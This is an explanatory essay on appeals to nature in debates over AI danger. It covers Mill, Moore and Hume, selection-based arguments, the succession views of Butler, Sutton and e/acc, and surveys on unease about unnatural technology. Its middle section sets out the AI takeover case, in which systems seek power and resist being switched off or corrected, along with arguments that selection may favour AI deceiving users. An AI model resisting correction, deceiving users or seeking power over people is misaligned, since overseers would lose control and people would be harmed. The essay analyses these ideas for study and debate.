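# Appeals to Nature in Arguments about Whether Advanced AI Is Dangerous

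## What "natural" means and what is inferred from it

An appeal to nature is an argument that something is good, safe or to be expected because it is natural, or the opposite because it is unnatural. Familiar examples appear on food labels and in disputes about vaccines. Both sides of the debate about whether advanced AI is dangerous also make such arguments. "Advanced AI" here means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work, and the danger is usually that people permanently lose control of them.

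In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI never went through natural selection and therefore has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued instead that competition will put AI systems through natural selection, which tends to produce selfishness. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, restated the optimistic view for chatbots, arguing that their goals come from their users' requests and not from any drive of their own.

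These authors reach different conclusions, but all think that natural selection gave living things their self-interest. They disagree about whether selection acts on AI. That is a question of fact, and none of their arguments depends on nature being good. Many other appeals to nature do depend on that, and the word "natural" makes the two kinds easy to confuse.

### Three senses of the word

John Stuart Mill, in *On Nature* (1874), distinguished two meanings of "nature". The wide meaning is the sum of the powers and properties of all things, together with everything that happens through them. A steam engine is natural in this sense because it runs on the force of expanding steam, and people only move its parts into place. The narrow meaning is whatever happens without deliberate human agency, so a steam engine is artificial in that sense.

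Arguments about AI often use "natural" in a further sense, to mean shaped by long selection. This sense only partly overlaps with Mill's narrow one. A hurricane happens without human help but was not shaped by selection, while a sheepdog was shaped by selection in which people chose the parents. Heylighen illustrates the difference selection makes by comparing a river with a thirsty animal. A river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself, but the animal will travel a long way to find a water hole, because selection eliminated organisms that failed to keep themselves alive.

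A chatbot is natural in the wide sense because it obeys the laws of physics, but unnatural in the narrow sense because people built it on purpose. Hendrycks disagrees with Zador and LeCun about whether selection shapes chatbots now or will in the future.

An argument can fail because it uses "natural" in two different senses. Someone might argue that people are part of nature, so whatever they make, including AI, is natural; that natural things settle into balance with the life around them; and that AI will therefore settle into balance with us. The first step is true only if "natural" means subject to the laws of nature. The second is plausible, at best, for species that have evolved together over a long time. Each step sounds reasonable alone, but no single sense of "natural" makes both true, so the argument doesn't support its conclusion.

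### The appeal to nature, the naturalistic fallacy and the is–ought gap

When the conclusion is about what is good, the appeal to nature has a simple form:

1. Whatever is natural is good.
2. X is natural.
3. So X is good.

The negative version is that whatever is unnatural is bad, AI is unnatural, and therefore AI is bad. Its first premise doesn't follow from the claim that everything natural is good, because someone could accept that claim and still think glasses are good. Both versions are logically valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The problem is the general premise, which is that whatever is natural is good in one version and that whatever is unnatural is bad in the other.

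Mill attacked that premise in each of its possible meanings. If nature is everything that happens according to natural law, then "follow nature" is empty advice, because a person who swallows poison follows nature as much as a person who eats dinner. If nature is what happens without human interference, the advice condemns all purposeful action, because digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes all alter the spontaneous course of things. Mill also wrote that killing and torture are among "nature's every-day performances". If nature's doing something were a sufficient reason for people to do it, they would have a sufficient reason to kill and torture.

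A defender of the appeal to nature can fall back on a weaker claim, the rule of thumb that natural things are mostly good for people. Evidence can count for or against this rule. But the support then comes from experience with those things, and "natural" is only a label for that experience.

Critics often call the appeal to nature the "naturalistic fallacy", a name that G. E. Moore introduced in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for a different mistake. In its second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore argues against the theory that "good" means some natural property, such as "pleasant" or "more evolved". He objected that one can still sensibly ask whether a thing with any such property is good. For instance, if "healthy" means "normal", it remains an open question whether the normal is good, since Shakespeare's excellence was not normal. William Frankena replied in 1939 that such questions prove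 little, because people can sensibly ask whether two things are identical even when they are.

The two supposed errors are distinct, whoever is right in that exchange. A hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" commits Moore's fallacy without praising anything for being natural. Trusting herbal tea because it is natural is an appeal to nature, but it doesn't require a definition of "good". People understandably confuse the two, because Moore also called it "certainly fallacious" to argue that a thing is good because it is natural, and he suspected that a mistaken definition of "good" often lay behind that argument.

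The gap between "is" and "ought" is a problem of inference. In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining why the second follow from the first. The argument "Stronger species have always displaced weaker ones, so we ought to make way for AI" has this gap. Adding the premise "whatever has always happened ought to happen" would close it, but would also make the argument's weak point obvious. An appeal to nature with all its premises written out therefore avoids Hume's objection, but its value premise is not believable.

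Hume also thought that premise hopeless. If "natural" means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is as unnatural as the most brutal cruelty. If it means "not artificial", neither virtue nor vice is natural, because people perform both good and bad actions by design.

### Value, track record and precedent

People draw different inferences from nature when they argue about AI. A value argument goes from "natural" to "good" or from "unnatural" to "bad", for example that nobody should build a thinking machine because it is against nature. A track-record argument goes from "has existed for a long time" to "is probably safe", and from "new" to "untested". For example, someone might point out that people have eaten a grain for thousands of years, while nobody has yet lived alongside a superhuman machine. A precedent argument goes from how living things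 behave, or how they came about, to how AI will behave. Zador and LeCun make this kind of argument, and so does Hendrycks.

Only the value argument needs the premise that nature is good. A track-record argument assumes that any serious harm would have appeared by now, which supports trusting an old bridge as much as an old crop. This reasoning is weak when harm is slow to appear or when nobody was in a position to notice it.

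A precedent argument uses a claim about causes to make a prediction, so even someone who finds nature appalling can make one. Hendrycks cites lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young as examples of what selection produces, not as behaviour to admire. Concluding that something should be done does require a value judgement, but the judgement is that losing control of AI would be bad, which people can believe whether or not they approve of nature.

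Mill and Moore, the two classic critics, both left room for this kind of reasoning. Mill wanted to replace the precept "follow nature" with "study nature", and gave the example of a person who walks into a powder magazine without thinking about the explosive force of gunpowder. Moore allowed that the theory of evolution might help show what people can attain and how, though he remarked that writers on ethics seldom gave it so humble a role. Calling a precedent argument an appeal to nature is therefore not enough to answer it. A critic has to show that the biology is wrong, or that the causes at work in living things are absent from AI.

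### The basic case for AI risk

Most of these arguments support or attack a line of reasoning that, on its face, does not depend on biology. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), sets it out in three steps before criticising it. First, if people build AI more capable than the most capable humans, it will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful and because training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Second, its goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to write human values down or how to reliably give a powerful system any particular goal. Third, because such systems would be more capable than people, they would end up in control of the future, either suddenly or gradually. Even a slightly wrong goal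 would be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that survival, resources and power help with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain that when people notice the goal is wrong and try to switch the system off or change it, the system has a reason to resist, and may well succeed if it is far more intelligent than they are.

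Other versions divide the argument differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's has six premises and covers the period up to 2070. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises Leonard Dung's version, which has four premises and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Arguments that don't depend on evolution are still easily phrased in evolutionary language. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has said of AI systems, "They want to survive like we do", drawing on a passage in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude 4. When a journalist asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton replied, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must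 survive to achieve the goals people gave it. His original remark sounds like a comparison with animals, but his reply is an argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on facts about animals.

The main disagreement is over whether agents that would benefit from power generally pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would be useful to many agents from the claim that they will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Grace makes a related point: a system can push towards a goal in ordinary circumstances without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Both sides keep returning to living things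 because they provide many examples of goal-seeking behaviour.

### Natural selection and evolved equilibrium

Natural selection changes a population when its members vary, pass on their traits and differ in reproductive success because of those traits. The geneticist Richard Lewontin called these three conditions variation, heredity and differential fitness. Hendrycks, who applies them to AI, uses "retention" instead of "heredity" because later versions only need to resemble earlier ones.

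Suppose 10 of 1,000 bacteria can resist an antibiotic, and that in the presence of the drug the resistant ones double in number every generation while the others only replace themselves. After ten generations there are 10,240 resistant bacteria and 990 ordinary ones, so resistance has gone from 1% of the population to 91%. Without variation, selection would have nothing to act on. Without heredity, the offspring of resistant bacteria would be no more resistant than the rest, and the gain would vanish each generation. Without a difference in fitness, resistance might become more or less common by chance, but selection wouldn't favor it.

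The conditions for selection don't include having genes or a body, so it makes sense to ask whether software meets them. If it does, that shows only that selection is happening. Which traits spread depends on the surroundings. Antibiotic resistance is useless without the antibiotic, and may be a burden. On a farm, where people decide which animals breed, docility spreads. Traits that spread need not be better in any other respect. Moore pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of the fittest to survive, and on a cooling Earth the survivor might be a species that we think far lower than ourselves.

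Selection can also leave competitors and enemies in an evolved equilibrium, a stable arrangement that persists because the parties adapted to or depend on each other. Lynx and snowshoe hares are a standard case. When hares are plentiful, lynx multiply. They then eat so many hares that food runs short and their own numbers fall, which lets the hares recover. Both populations rise and fall, but neither usually wipes out the other, because the lynx run short of food before the last hare is gone and because generations of being hunted have left hares that are hard to catch.

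Nothing aims at this balance, and it does not benefit individual hares. It lasts only as long as its causes do. When people bring a predator to an island, the birds there may have evolved no defence against it. If the predator can live on rats when the birds become scarce, it can eat the birds to extinction.

### When a comparison counts as evidence

How much should a fact about animals change anyone's mind about AI? The likelihood ratio gives a way to say. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it works on odds:

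new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If someone gives a claim about AI a probability of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which raises the probability to about 33%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves both unchanged, however striking the evidence is. A ratio of one half lowers the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

Cuckoos, which trick other birds into raising their young, might be offered as evidence that AI systems competing for users will come to deceive them. If nothing in the development of AI resembles natural selection, cuckoos would be just as likely to behave this way whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the cuckoo is only an illustration. If AI systems do vary, carry traits over from version to version and spread according to those traits, the cuckoo is a case of the same process. It is then some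 evidence about how readily that process favors deception, and the ratio is above 1. How far above depends on whether deceiving users benefits AI systems as deceiving hosts benefits cuckoos.

Citing more species adds less support than one might expect. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability from 20% to 50%. But a deceptive orchid and a deceptive cuckoo are not independent evidence about AI, because natural selection produced both. If selection has no counterpart in AI, a thousand such species provide no more evidence than one.

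So a comparison with nature is informative when the causal mechanism that produced a trait in living things is also at work in AI. Outward resemblance is a poor guide to whether it is. Mill observed that a ship floats by the same laws as a tree blown into the water. Someone who had seen only floating trees could predict quite well that a wooden hull would float, but would have no reason to expect it to grow leaves.

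## AI as the next stage of evolution

Some people who expect machines to surpass humanity think that nobody should try to prevent it. They see it as a continuation of the evolution of single cells into people, and conclude that it would be good or that nobody can stop it. The comparison is almost as old as Darwin's theory, though one of the first writers to develop it reached a very different conclusion.

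### From Butler to the effective accelerationists

In 1863 Samuel Butler, later a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He wrote that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants, and that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that machines would eventually keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and would probably treat them kindly, because they would need people to repair them and build new ones.

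Butler then called for "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that if anyone thought this impossible, it proved that human servitude had already begun. He was at least half joking, since he also imagined in the letter a fertile union between two steam engines. But he had noticed that someone can believe machines will naturally take over and treat that as a reason to fight them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its machines for this reason.

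The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the replacement of humans by machines, which Butler had proposed to fight in his letter. *Mind Children* (1988) compares this change to a speculative theory of the origin of life, in which clay crystals were the first things to replicate and organic molecules helped them before taking over. Moravec thought culture had likewise begun by helping human genes and would eventually replace them. He called intelligent machines our children, and in *Robot* (1999) urged people to give them every advantage and bow out when humans had nothing more to contribute.

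Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is now the best-known scientist to defend succession, the passing of power from people to AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, Sutton called it inevitable and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
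3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The successors Sutton describes could be AI systems or AI-augmented people, and the outcome could be good or bad. He still encouraged people to be proud. In his account, the universe has produced stars, then planets, then life, and is now producing designed beings. The abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and concludes that people should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Succession in Sutton's sense does not have to mean human extinction or even idleness. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, another 2026 interview, he rejected the suggestion that humans would become irrelevant and said the world would become more interesting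 for them.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded it under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the tendency of some matter to settle into arrangements that absorb energy from outside and give it off as heat. They infer that the universe favours whatever captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all arose this way. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe", and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Reason's *Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?* (2024) opens with Jezos's description of e/acc as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic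 god that created us". Verdon was still discussing the physics in 2026, for nearly 23 minutes of Manifold's interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

### Natural, therefore good

None of these writers sets out a formal proof. The value argument that Sutton's abstract and the e/acc notes suggest runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution, or the universe, tends to produce ever greater intelligence.
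2. Whatever evolution or the universe tends to produce is good.
3. Machines that surpass and replace people would be the next product of that tendency.
4. So it would be good for machines to surpass and replace people.

The second premise is open to Mill's objection that nature also kills and torments. A reader made the same point in a comment under the e/acc notes, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc's physics, uses the example of infant death. Nature tended to kill infants, and people did not conclude that they should respect that tendency. Anyone who thinks the doctor is wrong, or that vaccinating babies is right, rejects the premise.

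Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more, and infer that societies should preserve variety and competition. Appealing to fitness doesn't rescue the argument, because fitness here means success in leaving descendants. Suppose half a population has one offspring each and the other half three, for an average of 2, and offspring inherit their parent's number. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average is 2.5. The rise of 0.5 equals the variance in fitness (1) divided by the average (2), much as one would expect from the theorem.

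That calculation doesn't depend on what the two types are like. They could be orchids, or cells in a tumour, where the fastest-dividing cells spread until the patient dies. In a market, the corresponding quantity is how fast a firm or product spreads. It may spread because it is useful or because its customers are addicted to it, and the theorem applies either way. Competition may still be a good way to run an economy, but the evidence for that has to come from economies rather than from the theorem.

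### Does evolution aim at progress?

The first premise is also doubtful. The largest and most intricate organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this can be explained without a drive towards complexity. Life began near the minimum complexity that a living thing can have, so the only room for change was towards greater complexity.

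A simple model shows how complexity can increase even when evolution doesn't favour it. It starts with 1,000 lineages at complexity level 1, the minimum. At each step, a lineage has an even chance of moving up or down one level, except that a downward move at level 1 leaves it where it is. After three steps, on average, 125 lineages have reached level 4 and 375 are at level 1. Similarly, in real life, bacteria still vastly outnumber everything else. Many lineages have also become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their gut, and some cave fish have lost their eyes.

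Richard Dawkins replied that Gould had overlooked arms races. When predators and prey keep adapting to each other, selection can improve their eyes, legs and brains for millions of years. This is a kind of progress, but it is limited to traits that help in a particular contest, and it continues only while the contest lasts. A tapeworm, for example, doesn't need better eyes. And when a predator becomes a better hunter, the world doesn't become better for its prey.

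The e/acc case for a direction is meant to be deeper than biology, because it starts from physics. England's work builds on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which in simplified form is:

probability of a change ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(entropy produced)

A change that produces entropy equal to 10 times Boltzmann's constant is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, which is why billiard balls slow down on the cloth and never start moving again by themselves. England extended the relation to compare two possible end states of a system that an outside energy source keeps driving.

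*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no mistake in the derivation but argues that it can't support the conclusion. Average dissipation is only one of four terms that determine which end state is more likely. The others are how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could reverse, and how much dissipation varies between the possible routes. Mercury takes in and gives off roughly as much total solar energy as Earth does, yet has no life. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on bare soil or on a tree. England's result also doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, which has no known outside source of energy driving it. The physics explains how some driven systems can come to absorb energy well, but it doesn't show that the universe favors intelligence.

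### Natural, therefore inevitable

A second argument, often mixed with the first, makes no claim about what is good:

1. Machines that surpass and replace people would be the outcome of a natural tendency.
2. Nobody can stop a natural tendency.
3. So machines will surpass and replace people whatever anyone does.
4. Resisting what will happen whatever anyone does is pointless.
5. So resisting is pointless.

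"Tendency" can mean a law without exceptions or a trend that holds under certain conditions. The second premise is true of laws. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* remarks, a person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. But e/acc urges people to accelerate AI, which is pointless if they have no choice about it. If they have a choice, no such law is at work.

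People have often reversed trends. In most societies before the nineteenth century, roughly four in ten children or more died before adulthood. Today fewer than one in twenty worldwide die before age five. Smallpox killed people for many centuries before a vaccination campaign eradicated it, as the World Health Organization declared in 1980.

Trends in technology have changed course too. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although industry had been finding new uses for them for decades.

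These cases refute the general premise, but they don't show that people could stop AI. Manufacturers found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and bombs need materials that are hard to make and can be tracked. Software, however, is easy to copy, and the rewards for building more capable AI are enormous. Someone could reasonably conclude that stopping AI for good is very unlikely, but that conclusion would rest on facts about software, money and governments, not on AI being natural.

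Sutton's four reasons are better than the general argument because they are mostly of this practical kind. The first is true but proves less than it seems to, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol without a shared view of how to run the world. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. In the same interview Sutton observed that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and the few who do control them didn't gain that control by being the most intelligent people alive. Sutton could answer that a superintelligence would exceed people by far more than people exceed each other, and that "over time" allows for a long wait. Both replies have some force, but they make "inevitable" a forecast about the long run that leaves open much about when, how and on whose terms it would happen.

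The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed hardest on those open questions. He said that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s would still have had good reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. On the comparison with children, he said that parents don't plan a child's whole life but do try to pass on good values. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Under that condition, if most people refused succession, their refusal would count against going ahead, however natural the step might be.

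People can believe an outcome is inevitable without approving of it, as Butler's letter had already shown. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who thought that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and would permanently disempower humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, though he feared human extinction more.

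### Valuing intelligence for itself

Defenders of succession can best reply that they never meant to derive values from nature. They value intelligence, consciousness or complexity for its own sake, and mention evolution only to illustrate how such things have grown. Parts of the case fit this description. Jezos and bayeslord want to carry "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, which is a claim about what people owe to such systems and doesn't depend on how life evolved. In a conversation with Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), Daniel Faggella, who writes about what would make an AI a "worthy successor", discussed two traits that such a successor should have and some succession scenarios to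 avoid. If some successions are worth avoiding, being the next stage of evolution can't be what makes a succession good.

Someone who gives this reply avoids Mill's objection and the gap between "is" and "ought" by stating their values openly, but loses the support that the evolutionary story seemed to give. If they value consciousness, they have to ask whether the machines would be conscious, and if they value intelligence, they have to explain why more of it would make up for the loss of the people who already have it. They could also value intelligence and still want people to remain in charge, since a future could contain both.

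Jezos and bayeslord return to an appeal to nature when they say there is no need to worry about highly intelligent "zombies", systems without consciousness, because evolution and thermodynamics would put them at a disadvantage. This is a precedent argument. If it were correct, people who value consciousness could leave the outcome to competition. But the notes offer no evidence for it. Consciousness might help animals compete because of how brains happen to work, and a machine might do the same things without it. Even if conscious machines did win, their lives might not be good.

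The notes point out that people would never have existed if every species in our evolutionary tree had feared evolutionary forks. That gives people a reason to be glad about the past, but no reason to think that the species that died out along the way were better off for it. In the succession that e/acc supporters imagine, people may be in the position of those extinct species.

### What biologists mean by a major transition

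Sutton calls the arrival of designed intelligence "a major transition". Biologists use the same phrase as a technical term, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made standard in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Szathmáry has since joined Müller and Steels in warning about AI that can evolve. In a major transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants.

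The puzzle about multicellular life is how natural selection could act on clumps of cells as units before clumps could reproduce. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) illustrates one answer with a pond. Single-celled organisms have used up most of the oxygen in the water, so those that reach the surface grow much better, but they need something to hold on to. A cell sticks to a reed and divides until its descendants form a mat, which eventually grows too heavy and collapses. A cell from a mat on another reed then drifts across and starts a new mat on the empty reed.

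The mats now meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from each other because the reeds keep them apart, some leave more offspring mats than others, and offspring resemble their parents because a single cell founds each mat. Within a mat, fast-growing cells outgrow cells that grow slowly but produce more glue. But the slower cells make longer-lasting mats, so they can win in the long run. Over many rounds, selection between mats can produce a division of labour in which some cells build the mat and others disperse to found new ones. The spacing of the reeds first made the group a unit of selection, and Rainey calls this kind of outside support "ecological scaffolding".

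Rainey's laboratory tested the principle on partnerships between two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Sixty small wells began with equal numbers of each, which made them look yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, each with a sample of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, both colours persisted. So selection between groups can overcome selection within them. But the researchers were still selecting the communities at the end. Partners have so far come to keep the balance by themselves only in mathematical models.

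### Could people and AI become one individual?

In Rainey's view, people and their AI devices could become such a unit if the partnership as a whole varied, reproduced and passed on its traits. People already reproduce, and the devices would not have to if someone copied what a device had learned from the parents onto a device for their child. A law requiring everyone to carry a device and pass on its contents would play the role of the reeds. Families whose devices helped them have more surviving children would become more common, and over generations people might come to depend on the devices completely. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data.

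Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes. In the first, large AI systems that don't reproduce change the conditions under which people evolve. This isn't a full transition, because no human–AI unit has offspring. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of the complex cell did with each other. The third is the inheritance of devices, which Rainey thinks is the clearest candidate for an "autogenic" transition, meaning one that starts from something a lineage made for itself. A transition might also begin with companies. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system that could be copied to start similar firms, competition might favour the firms that copied themselves best and the employees who complied with the system.

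Handing down a phone may not meet the requirement of heredity, because a child's AI would have to resemble the parents' AI more than other people's. Today a company typically serves the same model to millions of people and replaces it for all of them at once, so a child could inherit only personal settings and stored conversations. Rainey makes a similar point about gut microbes, which would evolve as a unit with their hosts only if mothers passed them on and none arrived from elsewhere. Human generations also last decades, so AI could change radically before selection on human–AI pairs had much effect.

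Rainey's 2023 paper describes such transitions as likely and "imminently realizable", while the 2026 paper calls the analysis speculative. Neither paper recommends causing one. In 2023 Rainey worried that governments or religious groups might tamper with what parents' devices pass on. Rainey also described a different possible transition, to human colonies in which only a "queen" reproduces, as "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people alive today.

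The theory also does not imply that people would end up dominant. When two microbes merged into the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey writes that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI "would confer no protection".

Sutton describes a transition away from replication altogether, to a world in which AI systems design other AI systems. The transition Rainey describes depends on replication and keeps people as a working part of the new individual, so it can't be cited as biological support for machines replacing people.

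## AI as unnatural: what people's unease shows

While supporters of succession welcome AI as a product of nature, other people distrust it because it is artificial, or accuse its builders of "playing God". Many people who would never argue that everything unnatural is bad still feel uneasy about artificial things. If their unease is a response to real dangers, it could be evidence about AI, even though the argument that unnatural things are bad fails.

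### Preference for the natural

In 2004 the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues asked American students and other adults to compare natural and artificial foods and medicines. As Rudski, Osei and colleagues recount in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (2011), participants typically preferred the natural version even when the researchers described the two as chemically identical. In 2005 Rozin reported that people liked a natural thing less after someone had altered it, and even less after a second step had returned it to its original state.

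Psychologists divide the possible reasons for preferring natural things into two kinds, which Meng Li and Gretchen Chapman used as the framework for *Why Do People Like Natural?* (2012). Instrumental reasons concern effects, such as better health or less pollution. Ideational reasons are moral or aesthetic, such as a sense that the natural version is simply right. Rozin's results suggest that ideational reasons matter, since identical substances have identical effects, although some participants may not have believed the substances were identical. People also find it hard to say what "natural" means. According to *Bioengineering microbial communities*, they define it mainly by what is absent, such as additives, pollution and human interference.

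Food and medicine can have pleasant associations, so Rudski and colleagues tested harms instead. They gave 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, ten pairs of misfortunes. Each pair described the same harm, once with a mainly natural cause and once with a mainly artificial one. In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural cause than the artificial one. For equally severe electrical burns, 86 would rather be hurt by lightning and 28 by a downed power line, while 71 had no preference. Yet 127 of the 185 thought lightning was scarier, so fear can't explain that choice.

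Some of the pairs differed in more than naturalness. One compared a dog bite with a stabbing, which involves an attacker who means harm. Another compared inherited lung cancer with lung cancer from smoking, which people may blame on the patient. The researchers therefore asked another 91 people about responsibility and outrage. Their answers did not seem to explain the whole preference, but ten pairs are too few to separate these influences well.

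Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, found a similar pattern in four experiments. Participants judged the same outcome, such as a given number of dead birds, more harshly when people had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power after reading identical information about risk. The feelings each hazard aroused statistically accounted for the difference in judgments of the outcomes.

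### Aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, studied a more specifically moral reaction, the aversion to "playing God", among Americans recruited online. In their first study, 82 people rated how much each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, amounted to playing God, and another 82 rated how acceptable each one was. The more a procedure seemed like playing God to the first group, the less acceptable it tended to be to the second (a correlation of −0.50). In the second study, 365 people made both judgements. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for autonomous military drones and −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate.

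The next three studies used a questionnaire to measure how averse each person was to playing God in general. Among 304 people making decisions about government budgets, those who were more averse gave less to the National Science Foundation but more to the Department of Defense. Among 275 people who could keep a 30-cent bonus or give it away, those who were more averse gave less to stem cell research. Another 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. Those who were more averse favoured the charity that did not use genetically modified rice, even though the researchers had told everyone that the rice was the better solution. The effects on donations were small.

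Novelty made a difference too. Waytz and Young told 494 people about an established way of manipulating cells in the human body, which had known risks, and a new way that reduced those risks. On seven-point scales, participants rated the new practice slightly higher for playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). A further study of 903 people repeated this comparison for some participants and told the others about an old and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. For sentencing, novelty made no difference to ratings of playing God, and people found the new practice more acceptable.

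In the last study, some people wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, and others wrote about cooking a meal. One participant's example of playing God was giving birth to a daughter. The 743 people who managed the task then rated the 19 scientific procedures. Those who had written about playing God found the procedures slightly more acceptable, with averages of 4.06 and 4.04 against 3.82 for the cooking group, so familiarity apparently weakens the aversion.

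Waytz and Young expected it to influence opposition to AI as well, but their only test of this was the question about drones. Results about food or cells may not carry over to AI, since the effect of novelty did not carry over even from cells to sentencing.

### Does unnaturalness predict opposition to AI?

The most direct evidence comes from *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with or to AI. Each participant saw 12 of these, marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

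Unnaturalness predicted lower acceptability even after the researchers controlled for the other four qualities. Among uses by organisations, one that everybody called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise identical one that nobody did. For personal uses, the difference was about 1.6 points. Together, the five qualities explained 91% of the variation in average acceptability.

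Some of that fit may have come from people calling a use unnatural because they already disliked it. To check, the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities still explained 47% of the variation. People with experience of a particular use also tended to find it less unnatural. Experience may reduce the feeling, as in Waytz and Young's last study, or people who never had the feeling may be more willing to try AI.

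People can oppose a use of AI without fearing that AI will escape human control. *God or the Machine?* (2026) comes closer to measuring fear. Its first study linked religiosity to anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. Its second asked 411 religious Americans how threatening they found AI and tested whether aversion to playing God, among other attitudes, might explain the link. The researchers concluded that moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may play a part. However, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) cites the popularity of religious chatbots as a sign that religious people can be both wary of AI and open to it.

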